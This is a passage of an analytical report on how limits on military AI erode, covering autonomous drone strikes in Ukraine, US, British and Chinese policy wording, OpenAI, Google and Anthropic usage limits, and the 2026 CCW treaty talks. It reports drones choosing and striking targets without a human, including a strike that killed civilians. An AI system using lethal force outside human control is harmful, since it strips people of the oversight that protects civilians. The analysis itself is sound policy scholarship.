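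It is harder to say how much difference the autonomy made to the deaths. People in the Russian military chose to attack a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials told Kramer that the tests had been aimed at civilian objects such as fuel pumps, and at military recruitment centres. A pilot watching the video might have seen Bubynets running and turned away, or might have steered round the wall and hit the propane, which could have killed more people. Many of the thousands of Ukrainian civilians killed in Russian air attacks died because of decisions people made.

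The Zaporizhzhia drone's software also had less freedom than that of the drones in the 2024 test near Bakhmut. Its operators had reportedly chosen both the place and the kind of object to hit, while the test drones could attack anything in their area. Yet only the Zaporizhzhia drone killed civilians, because its operators had sent it into a city. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing where a drone is flying as well as how much freedom its software has.

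### Several announcements of the first autonomous killing

New Scientist's headline about the 2024 test said that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers "for the first time". The magazine had already reported a possible first autonomous attack on people in 2021, after a UN panel of experts wrote about the civil war in Libya. The panel said that in 2020, forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

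The panel described the Kargu-2's capabilities more clearly than its use. It did not clearly say that one had attacked anyone in that mode, or that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The Libyan report is therefore the weakest of the three, even though it comes from a more independent body than the others.

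The announcements continued in 2026. Two came from an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In June, OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) called the Bakhmut test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat, although the only evidence was one manufacturer's account. In August, OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) described the Zaporizhzhia strike as "one of the first confirmed cases". It also said the drone had selected and struck the petrol station, but in fact the operators had selected the station and the drone had missed it. Bondar was more careful, telling Kramer that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths.

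Even a complete record of these attacks might not settle which was the first autonomous one, because diplomats have not agreed on how much a machine must choose for itself to count as autonomous. Older weapons also strike without an operator picking each target: a landmine kills whoever steps on it, and some missiles search for a ship or a radar after launch. Claims of autonomous drone attacks had also circulated before 2026. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare, had seen Russian drones finding and striking targets without an operator. But the Institute for the Study of War wrote at about the same time that drones with machine vision still relied on people to tell targets apart.

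There are several disputed cases of drones choosing their own targets, and each became public weeks, months or years after the event. Campaigners and diplomats therefore have no clear first case to point to as a line that somebody crossed.

### What Ukraine and Russia say, and what they test

Ukrainian defence ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. Small Wars Journal says that Ukraine prohibits AI in that stage altogether, but this can't be literally true, because it would outlaw the target lock that Ukrainian units openly use. UNITED24 Media also says that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, and Bondar said in 2025 that there was only a government white paper with no legal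 force. So Ukraine seems to have an instruction to its armed forces that the ministry could change fairly easily, and it probably has no law on the subject.

Some officials may want to change it. At the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke, others said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

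The clearest evidence that Ukraine has gone further comes from Fedorov, who was defence minister for the first half of 2026. After his dismissal he told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine had tested a drone that chose its own targets and had no radio connection to a pilot. He said that Ukraine had not mass-produced it, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the tests. His account is better evidence than Kokhanovskyy's remark because he had run the ministry. It also seems to conflict with a rule that a person must verify every target, unless the ministry exempts tests.

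Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Ukrainian military officials still said that people made the decision to use lethal force, while developers warned that autonomous weapons were getting closer. That month, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop the development", 2026) described the Bumblebee, a drone made by a company of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that can work with or without a pilot. With such a weapon, whether people make the decision to use lethal force depends on how each unit chooses to use it.

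Russia has been less willing even to endorse the principle. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia was one of three that voted against it, and Ukraine was one of 15 that abstained. Ukrainian officials say that the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia have come in waves since May 2026. In September, Anthropic said it had stopped a group in Russia from using Claude to develop a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones (The Insider, *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, 2026). This shows that one group tried to develop such a swarm, but not that the Russian army has one.

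Neither government has announced that it now accepts machines choosing whom to kill. Ukraine still says it does not, much as the US Navy kept the submarine rules in its manual after 1941. But Fedorov described the Crimean tests as a promising technology, not as an exception that needed an excuse. By the signs set out at the start, that is more worrying than the tests themselves. He did not visibly lose support over it. In a July poll, 72 percent of Ukrainians opposed his dismissal, though the question was about him, not his drones.

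### Whether a country fighting for survival can hold back alone

The case for Ukraine's tests is that Ukraine is short of soldiers, while Russia has more of them, jams Ukrainian drones and hunts their pilots. If Ukraine gave up autonomous drones and Russia did not, Ukraine would lose people and perhaps the war, and the weapons would spread anyway. Fedorov told Kramer, in *Enter the killer robots*, that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and would protect the countries that had them. Illia, the soldier who had seen AI lock onto civilian vehicles, thought Ukraine had to answer Russian violations in kind.

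Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He also called the idea of a human in the loop "nonsensical", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, Ukraine would lose little by removing human operators. But his criticism applies more to the officers in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on a name than to a drone pilot, who can often see on camera what the target is.

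Some experts go further and say that weapons should have to carry AI. An artillery shell lands where the gunner aimed it, even if a school bus has since arrived there, while an AI drone with a camera might recognise the bus and turn away. This is a good argument for replacing shells with such drones, provided the software works, but a much weaker one for replacing drones that already have a pilot and a camera.

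The ICRC opposes weapons that select and attack people without human control. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds called for a binding treaty by 2026 in Swissinfo's *‘We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons’* (2024), and told UNITED24 Media in August 2026 that there was "clearly" a need for clarity. A treaty would address the problem of holding back alone, since the same rules would bind every state that joined, but it would do little for Ukraine while Russia stayed outside it. Governments took up the question again at the UN in November 2026.

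Other replies don't depend on Russia's behaviour. Humanitarian law binds a defending country as much as an invader, because civilians near an attack are just as vulnerable when the attacking army has a just cause. In Ukraine's case, many of those civilians are its own citizens. It has tested the drones in occupied Crimea, where people it wants to free live. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, adds that automated force will do the most harm to people who can neither build such weapons nor defend themselves against them.

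Another objection is that autonomous targeting makes criminal responsibility harder to prove. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators at Zaporizhzhia selected "a target category, not a victim", so a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone intended those deaths. This is less of an obstacle than he suggests if the operators deliberately sent the drone to attack a civilian petrol station, because that decision would itself be the crime. His point is stronger where people choose a lawful category, such as military trucks, and the software mistakes a bus for one. Without video or a data link from the drone, investigators might never learn what it had detected. Human Rights Watch also objects that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it and are using the battlefield as a testing ground.

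Ukrainian soldiers disagree about how much AI should do. Vasyl, who commanded a drone unit, told AI Frontiers that AI should only guide munitions to coordinates set in advance. Danilo, from another brigade, said that a human "must necessarily participate in all processes". Like Illia, both were fighting for survival, and they had more to lose from a useless restriction than diplomats in Geneva did.

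The survival argument is convincing for drones that finish an attack on a target the pilot has chosen, because otherwise the drone would often crash and the pilot would be in greater danger. The argument is weaker, on the evidence so far, for drones that choose their own targets. Drones hit few targets in the 2024 test, and Ukraine has not mass-produced the drone it tried in Crimea. Ukraine would also lose rather little by keeping such weapons away from places where civilians live. But if the drones improve or jamming gets worse, more soldiers will die because of that restriction, and commanders will have a stronger reason to ask for an exception.

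## Written limits on military AI: governments, companies and the UN talks

Ukraine's instruction that a person must verify each target is one of many written limits on military AI. Several governments and AI companies have published limits since 2012, and most have revised them at least once. Comparing each text's first and latest versions shows what officials and executives were willing to promise in public and when they stopped, though not what armies do.

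### The American directive of 2012 and its revision

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, operator training and a legal review. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. People often describe the directive as a ban on autonomous weapons or a requirement to keep a human in the loop, but a weapon that found and killed people by itself could in principle be approved under it.

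American officials told the CCW in 2018 that the word "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgment could differ between weapons and even between the functions of one weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Core requirement | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same words |
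| Definition of an autonomous weapon | Selects and engages targets without further intervention by a "human operator" | The same, but with "operator", defined as a person |
| Defensive weapons that need no senior review | Supervised weapons protecting crewed bases, ships and vehicles | Also supervised weapons protecting remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels |
| Ethical principles for AI | None existed | Weapons must comply with the principles the department adopted in 2020 |

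Dropping the word "human" caused some alarm but changed nothing, given the definition. The wider exemption matters more. The original one covered systems like Phalanx, which protect crews who may die if they wait for a person to approve each shot, and that reason doesn't apply to an uncrewed boat. The exemption is still fairly narrow, since the weapons must be supervised and may select only equipment, not people, as targets. Overall, the 2023 revision added about as many safeguards as it removed, so it is hard to call it a loosening.

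The directive is an internal policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. But Congress requires the department to report any change within 30 days, which makes a silent revision difficult. Tan (2026) was still calling for an update in July 2026 in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, arguing that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

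### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters led by a four-star officer, to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Each armed service would also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

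A Pentagon memo of 30 November set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. The new command needs legislation. The memo's two signatories wrote that if Congress does not provide it, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

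None of this changes Directive 3000.09. Despite the command's name, much of its equipment will presumably be ordinary drones with pilots. But the approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is about building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange". It does not mention human judgment, though a mission statement need not repeat every rule that applies to a command. The longer-term effect on the military's habits may matter more, since armed services tend to resist limits on methods they have trained for, as German submariners did in 1939. The United States would be creating an organisation whose budget and promotions depend on autonomous warfare, and its officers are likely to interpret the word "appropriate" in the directive loosely.

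### Britain and "context-appropriate" involvement

British ministers have loosened their wording more visibly than the Americans:

| Date | Source | Words about the human role |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Military doctrine | Weapons always under control, as "an absolute guarantee of human oversight" |
| 2022 | Policy on defence AI | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets |
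| 2024 | Submission to the UN | No weapons without such involvement, or outside human responsibility |
| November 2024 | Internal rules on defence AI | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| May 2026 | Armed forces minister | A human in the loop, but with the ability to remove that person "when required" |

Britain's 2017 promise not to build autonomous weapons, quoted in an article carried by The Verge Today, was weaker than it sounded. British doctrine at the time reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's broader intent. No such weapon existed, so the promise did not require Britain to give up any. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition differed from those of other governments.

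The 2022 policy dropped that definition and recognised that some weapons would be unacceptable. In *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, the campaign group Article 36 called the recognition of a line significant but said the policy lacked detail. The new line was also easier to move than the old one. In 2024 the UK government told the UN that it had no fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons operating "without context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. Under this definition, a weapon is acceptable if the ministry considers its human involvement appropriate, even if nobody sees the target. In an undated answer published by Parallel Parliament, a minister promised human involvement "across the system lifecycle from development to deployment", so an engineer's work years before an attack could count towards that involvement.

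In May 2026 the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that defence ministers were re-examining whether people should always choose the targets, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop" and said that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. He said his views were consistent with existing policy. International lawyers consulted by the newspaper partly supported him, since no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions.

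Carns spoke in Latvia about three weeks after two Ukrainian drones hit a Latvian oil facility by mistake. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was considering another theory, that the drones were aimed at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the wrong one by themselves. The accident had added to officials' concerns about autonomous weapons, but Carns still argued for keeping the option.

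The newspaper reported a debate but no decision. The next official statement was the UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published in June. It committed more than £5 billion over four years to autonomous systems and £1.8 billion to a "Digital Targeting Web" intended to speed up decisions about what to strike. A new taskforce received £100 million for several AI projects, including swarms of uncrewed systems. The chapter on AI announces no change to the 2022 wording. It promises "clear policy frameworks" on the responsible use of AI later, so the government funded the weapons before settling how much a person must decide.

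Britain's allies use similar words. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, gives NATO's wording as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Under any of these texts, a commander could defend a ten-minute review of a target or, in some circumstances, no review at all.

### China's narrow definition

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Although this sounds stricter than anything the United States or Britain has offered, the proposal does not cover developing such weapons. China also defines them by five features, including that nobody can intervene at any point during the attack, that nobody can switch the weapon off, and that the weapon learns and expands its own abilities beyond what people expect.

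Hardly any army would want such a weapon. The ban would not cover a drone that chose its own target but had an off switch, or the drone that Russia sent to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia if its software could not learn in flight. In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and its unacceptable category was similarly narrow. China could endorse a prohibition without giving up anything it planned to build, as Britain could in 2017.

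China accepted one clearer limit in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That limit is specific, and neither government seems to want a machine to make that decision, so it is more like the ban on blinding lasers than a general duty of control. The two governments have grown less willing to sign even soft commitments on conventional weapons. Both endorsed the call to action at the 2023 summit in The Hague, but at the third summit in the series, in Spain in February 2026, they declined to endorse a text that 35 of 85 countries supported.

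### What OpenAI and Google removed

In January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the uses banned by its usage policy. It kept a rule against using its models to develop or use weapons, and said it wanted to allow national security work such as defending software against hackers. This was a reasonable explanation, since the old wording would have barred an army from using ChatGPT for its payroll. By the end of the year, though, OpenAI had announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defences against drones.

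In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven. Google then let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that broke international norms. In February 2025 it removed the whole list of excluded uses. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified this by saying that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

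Google's change is the clearest case of erosion among these texts. The company kept a specific prohibition for almost seven years, then replaced it with the less specific wording that governments favour. OpenAI's change was closer to a narrowing, at least at first. Neither company needed anyone's consent, and neither faced much backlash from customers. Company limits are in this respect weaker than a military directive, because an executive can change them quickly.

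### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US military since 2024 under terms that excluded certain uses. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to add an "any lawful use" clause to its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to nearly all of this but refused to drop two exclusions, one for mass surveillance of people in the United States and one for fully autonomous weapons.

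Amodei set out the company's case in a public statement on 26 February. He thought autonomous weapons might prove necessary for national defence, but argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them without a person and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also argued that the law on surveillance had not kept up. Agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

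The Pentagon said that it had no wish to do either thing, but it objected to letting a supplier decide. Officials argued that elected leaders and the law set the limits on the armed forces, and that a commander in the middle of an operation should not have to ask a company in San Francisco for approval. This is a strong argument, because Amodei is not accountable to voters and the next executive with a veto might use it for worse reasons. But it doesn't explain why the department refused to write down a limit it claimed to observe already. Suppliers often attach conditions to their products, and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere.

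On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, finding that they were probably an unlawful punishment for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Defense Department contracts but able to work for other agencies while the cases continued.

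OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. By its published account, the military may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The agreement cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and OpenAI says this standard will continue to apply even if the department later loosens its policy. Fixing the baseline is a sensible protection against gradual change, but this baseline requires only "appropriate" judgment. OpenAI also kept some technical control by running the models on its own cloud and not on weapons, which may restrict the military more than the agreement's wording does.

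The dispute shows that a company can hold a limit under heavy pressure, but Anthropic's limit covered little. It applied to weapons that fire by themselves, so it did not rule out using Claude within Maven in the war with Iran, where a person still approved the strikes. Nor did it cover software that only makes recommendations, which has accounted for most of the documented decline in checking. The limit also rests on the models being unreliable, so Anthropic will have less reason to keep it as they improve.

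The penalty is also unusual, because in most of the conflicts in this history a party that broke a norm faced none. Here the government punished a company for insisting on a norm, and other suppliers will have noticed.

### From guiding principles to a draft, 2014 to 2025

The talks at the CCW moved in the opposite direction for a decade, though very slowly. Its members set up an expert group in 2016 and endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Russia, China and the United States all accepted the principles, but they were not binding and did not specify what any operator had to do.

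A majority wanted to begin treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference, but a few military powers, including Russia, blocked this. In 2023 the members instead told the expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

The group produced a fairly detailed draft that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In September 2025, 42 states declared it ready for formal negotiation. They included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, but not Britain, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The Cove describes these states as advocating "meaningful human control", but the draft they endorsed was meant to preserve "appropriate human judgement", in the words Article 36 quotes. Supporters of a treaty had thus already adopted the American term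 "appropriate", presumably to keep the United States in the talks.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia held up the opening proceedings in a dispute over the rights of observers. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) were leading a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. A clear majority supported a proposal to finish by 2028.

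The fullest account of the drafting comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He favours a treaty, and the decisive meetings took place behind closed doors, but he gives the wording at each stage:

| Time | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
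| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, and develop further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | First a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
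| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version shortly before five in the morning. Under it, members will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but they have not agreed on what the instrument will contain or whether it will be binding.

Most of the concessions came from the treaty's supporters, who were trying to win over Russia and the United States. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The second objection was strange, because the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Russia has argued for years that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States has taken a similar view, and adds that autonomous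 weapons could spare civilians by attacking more accurately. The draft language about codifying existing law, with new rules only where necessary, fits that position well.

It is less certain how to divide the blame. Løvold holds both governments responsible and describes them gradually weakening the text together. The Guardian attributes the collapse to Russia, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Russia seems to have made the final objections alone. Nobody outside the meeting can tell whether the Americans would have accepted the two o'clock version or were content to let Russia reject it for them.

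The change of verb probably matters less than the headlines suggested, because governments have written binding treaties under a mandate to "elaborate" one. Russia itself sponsored the 2019 UN resolution that set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted that convention five years later. But that mandate named a convention as the goal. In Geneva the supporters also lost the word "protocol", so a government can now work on the instrument in good faith for two years and then propose a list of voluntary practices. A mandate to "negotiate" would also have required consensus on the final text.

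The outcome was a defeat compared with the proposal most states wanted, but a very small advance on the 2023 mandate, moving from formulating the "elements" of an instrument to elaborating the instrument itself. A Russian state outlet, Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026), presented the decision as an agreement to draw up rules within two years. It quoted the conference president as saying that the work would establish which weapons humanitarian law requires states to ban and which they may regulate instead. If he is right and Russia allows it, the missing prohibitions and restrictions could return under another name.

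Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch both called the result inadequate. The Guardian wrote that the CCW had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is nearly right. Its members last restricted a weapon in the mid-1990s, when they banned blinding lasers and tightened the rules on landmines. They adopted another protocol in 2003, but it mostly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Treaty supporters are now considering other routes.

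### Votes at the UN and support for a treaty

Support for a binding treaty has grown a great deal since the talks began. By 2019, about 30 states had called for a ban. Halfway through the 2026 conference, 98 supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and The Guardian put the number at more than 100. The 2019 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable, because a state can support a treaty without supporting a complete ban. If all 98 states were parties to the CCW, they made up about three-quarters of its 128 parties.

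The General Assembly, unlike the CCW, decides by majority, so governments cannot hide behind somebody else's veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted each autumn since 2023 on a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons:

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The resolutions pass by enormous majorities, though these have shrunk slightly. They call only for consultations, reports and progress in Geneva, and voting for one does not commit a state to changing any weapon. The most important shift was by the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025, alongside Russia.

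Support is concentrated among states that would give up least, such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which have no large autonomous weapons programmes. France and Germany also support negotiations, which is more impressive because both have substantial arms industries. However, nearly every naval power backed the prize rules in 1936, and that did not help when the main submarine fleets went to war.

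### A norm still forming, or one already eroding

Some of these texts do show erosion. Google abandoned a specific prohibition. British ministers went from an absolute guarantee of human involvement to "context-appropriate" involvement, and by 2026 one minister was arguing for the power to remove human involvement altogether. The American government voted against a resolution it had twice supported, and penalised a company for keeping a limit that the government said it had no intention of crossing.

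Other parts of the record don't fit the pattern of gradual erosion. The core sentence of Directive 3000.09 stayed the same between 2012 and 2023, and it never set a minimum level of human judgment. The CCW had no text on autonomous weapons before 2014, and went from general principles to a detailed draft in about ten years. States have not yet agreed on a rule, so none can erode, but they may also fail to agree on one.

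Both processes are probably under way, among different governments. Most states are converging on the view that the law should ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Several of the states best able to build such weapons have used vague wording to keep their options open without rejecting the principle. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, this is still mainly a dispute about how to apply the norm. Even Carns said that there must be a human in the loop before he described exceptions. Russia's refusal to accept the word "prohibitions" comes closer to denying that there should be a norm.

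Whether written limits change military practice could depend on timing. The CCW's new instrument is due by 2028, the American command should be partly working by October 2027, and British money for autonomous systems is available now. Negotiators codifying existing law will be strongly tempted to codify existing practice too, as happened with air defence. If armies are used to drones that choose their own targets within a set area by then, a binding text requiring "appropriate human judgement" could leave their practice unchanged.

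## What the cases share and where they differ

Comparing the cases by the five signs of erosion shows that a rule's text is a poor guide to what armed forces do. In most of the cases where they stopped obeying a limit, its wording stayed the same or later became stricter. Each row below starts from the text or declared policy in force before the change, except for air defence, which had hardly any of either.

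| Case | Compliance | Justification offered | Reaction of others | Wording | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, 1914–18 | Restored in 1916, abandoned in 1917 | Reprisal for the British blockade | American threats, then war | Same, later stricter | Very heavy |
| Submarines, 1939–45 | Collapsed within months | Enemy ships would resist; blame put on mines | Britain and the United States did the same | Same | No prison time for it |
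| City bombing, 1939–53 | Collapsed twice | Retaliation; towns called military targets | Others did the same | Read more loosely, stricter in 1977 | None |
| Poison gas since 1925 | Mostly kept, with serious breaches | Usually denial | From silence to outrage | Stricter in 1993 | Light until 2013 |
| Blinding lasers since 1995 | Largely kept | Little to justify | Little to react to | New ban | Hardly tested |
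| Automated air defence | No clear starting standard | Missiles arrive too fast | Accidents criticised, automation accepted | Same in US law | Compensation, no discipline over the Vincennes |
| Targeted killing since 2001 | Practice spread | Self-defence against an "imminent" threat | Pakistan objected, many stayed silent | "Imminent" read more loosely | Few consequences |
| AI-recommended targets | People approve, but reportedly check less | Israel denied it, American officials praised the speed | Critics stressed deaths more than checking | Mostly the same | None announced |
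| Self-targeting drones in Ukraine | Tests reported on both sides | Jamming and survival | Campaigners objected | Ukraine's rule the same, looser one discussed | None known |

The table's cells leave out a lot, especially in the row on gas, which covers a century, but the justifications are fairly consistent. Governments claimed an exception, denied the act or said that the rule did not cover it. Hardly any said that the norm was obsolete. Nearly every norm in the table would look healthy if judged only by these justifications.

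### What keeps recurring

Obeying the limit was a serious military disadvantage in nearly every case where it failed. A submarine captain had to surface in front of enemy guns, night bombers could not find factories, and Russian units hunted Ukrainian drone pilots. Armies usually lost much less by giving up gas or blinding lasers. Of everything the failures have in common, this disadvantage best separates them from the limits that held. The pattern is imperfect, because gas would have helped the Americans clear caves on the Pacific islands and they still did not use it.

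Governments also stretched the wording of rules to allow what they wanted to do. "Military objective" came to include workers' morale, "imminent" came to include threats with no known date, and governments treated merchant ships that might resist as if they were already resisting. British ministers have done something similar with human involvement in weapons. But Germany in 1917 and the US Navy in 1941 ordered their submarines to attack without first reinterpreting the rules, and the total ban on using gas left little wording to stretch.

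Governments usually cited the enemy's conduct as their excuse for loosening limits, but the argument has changed. In 1915 and 1940, they said they were responding to something the enemy had already done, which implied that they would stop if the enemy did. In 2026, the British armed forces minister, Al Carns, instead cited what adversaries would do in future. No enemy can disprove that by behaving well, so this argument has no natural end. Other changes did not depend on an enemy breach. American naval officers planned unrestricted submarine warfare before Pearl Harbor, and navies automated their air defences because missiles were fast.

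Secrecy varies more across the cases. Germany announced its war zone in 1915, and American officials promoted Maven at a conference, but the public did not hear of the reported drone test near Bakhmut for about two years. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes", according to Bode, but stressed the operator's role after a UN panel linked the drone to attacks in Libya. Secrecy delays objections until the practice is established. It can also protect a limit, as it probably did after the gas disaster at Bari.

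Most of the people and governments that broke these limits faced little punishment. Baker traces the norm against bombing civilians to break their morale from 1899 into this century, and finds that enforcement explains its strength better than technology or the leadership of a dominant power. The dominant power often weakened the norm, so enforcement by others mattered more. The submarine rule partly fits this finding, since the United States enforced it in 1916 and broke it in 1941. But weak punishment doesn't guarantee that a breach will spread. Italy faced only brief, limited sanctions after using gas in Ethiopia, and the European armies still didn't use gas against each other in the Second World War.

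Limits eroded in small steps, each judged against the one before, most clearly in the British bombing directives of 1939 to 1942 and the German submarine orders of 1939–40. Automation in air defence and in Ukrainian drones spread in roughly the same way. The German decision of 1917, the American order of 1941 and the burning of North Korean towns did not follow this pattern, and in the North Korean case most of the change took three days. The Israeli army reportedly switched to accepting lists from software only about two weeks into its war. Gradual erosion is therefore common in these cases, but about as many limits were dropped suddenly under military pressure.

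### Vaughan and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan has the best-known explanation of why people inside an organisation fail to notice a gradual change. It came from her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven crew. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Managers overruled them and launched at 36°F. Vaughan expected to find that NASA had broken its own rules, but she found that it had followed its decision procedure consistently.

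Vaughan calls the process the normalisation of deviance. In *System Effects*, she writes that a first decision to accept a flaw sets a precedent if nothing obviously goes wrong. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, but the shuttle kept coming back. Damage on one flight was often followed by little or none on the next, so the engineers seemed to have fixed the problem. When something new went wrong, they put it down to unusual circumstances. When the same damage kept appearing, they came to see its regularity as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

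NASA held a formal review before every launch, and anyone could object, but the reviews didn't stop the gradual acceptance of damage. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, so each review passed on the engineers' conclusions and made them harder to question later. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way NASA's division of work obscured how serious the damage was, even though nobody hid it. Newcomers who found the practice odd learned that "this is the way we do it here".

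A commander who approves a target from a software-assembled file is in a similar position to those reviewers. At Minab, some staff relied on Maven to flag a problem. The Patriot deaths of 2003 fit too, because the Army had carried on despite repeated warnings from exercises.

An army may get even fewer of the signals that NASA misread. NASA's engineers could examine the seals after each flight, but an officer who approves a strike on the wrong house may never find out who was in it.

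However, Vaughan's account is about people who believe their actions are safe. The Israeli officers who described Lavender said they knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and the British Cabinet approved a directive that named civilian morale as the target. Both groups knowingly accepted harm to other people.

### A shifting baseline, worked through

In a hypothetical army, officers spend 20 minutes reviewing each proposed target, and every new version of their software cuts that time by 30 per cent. Outside observers object only if review time falls by more than half. Observers who compare each version with the previous one never object, while those who compare it with the original 20 minutes object after the second update, when review time has fallen to 9.8 minutes.

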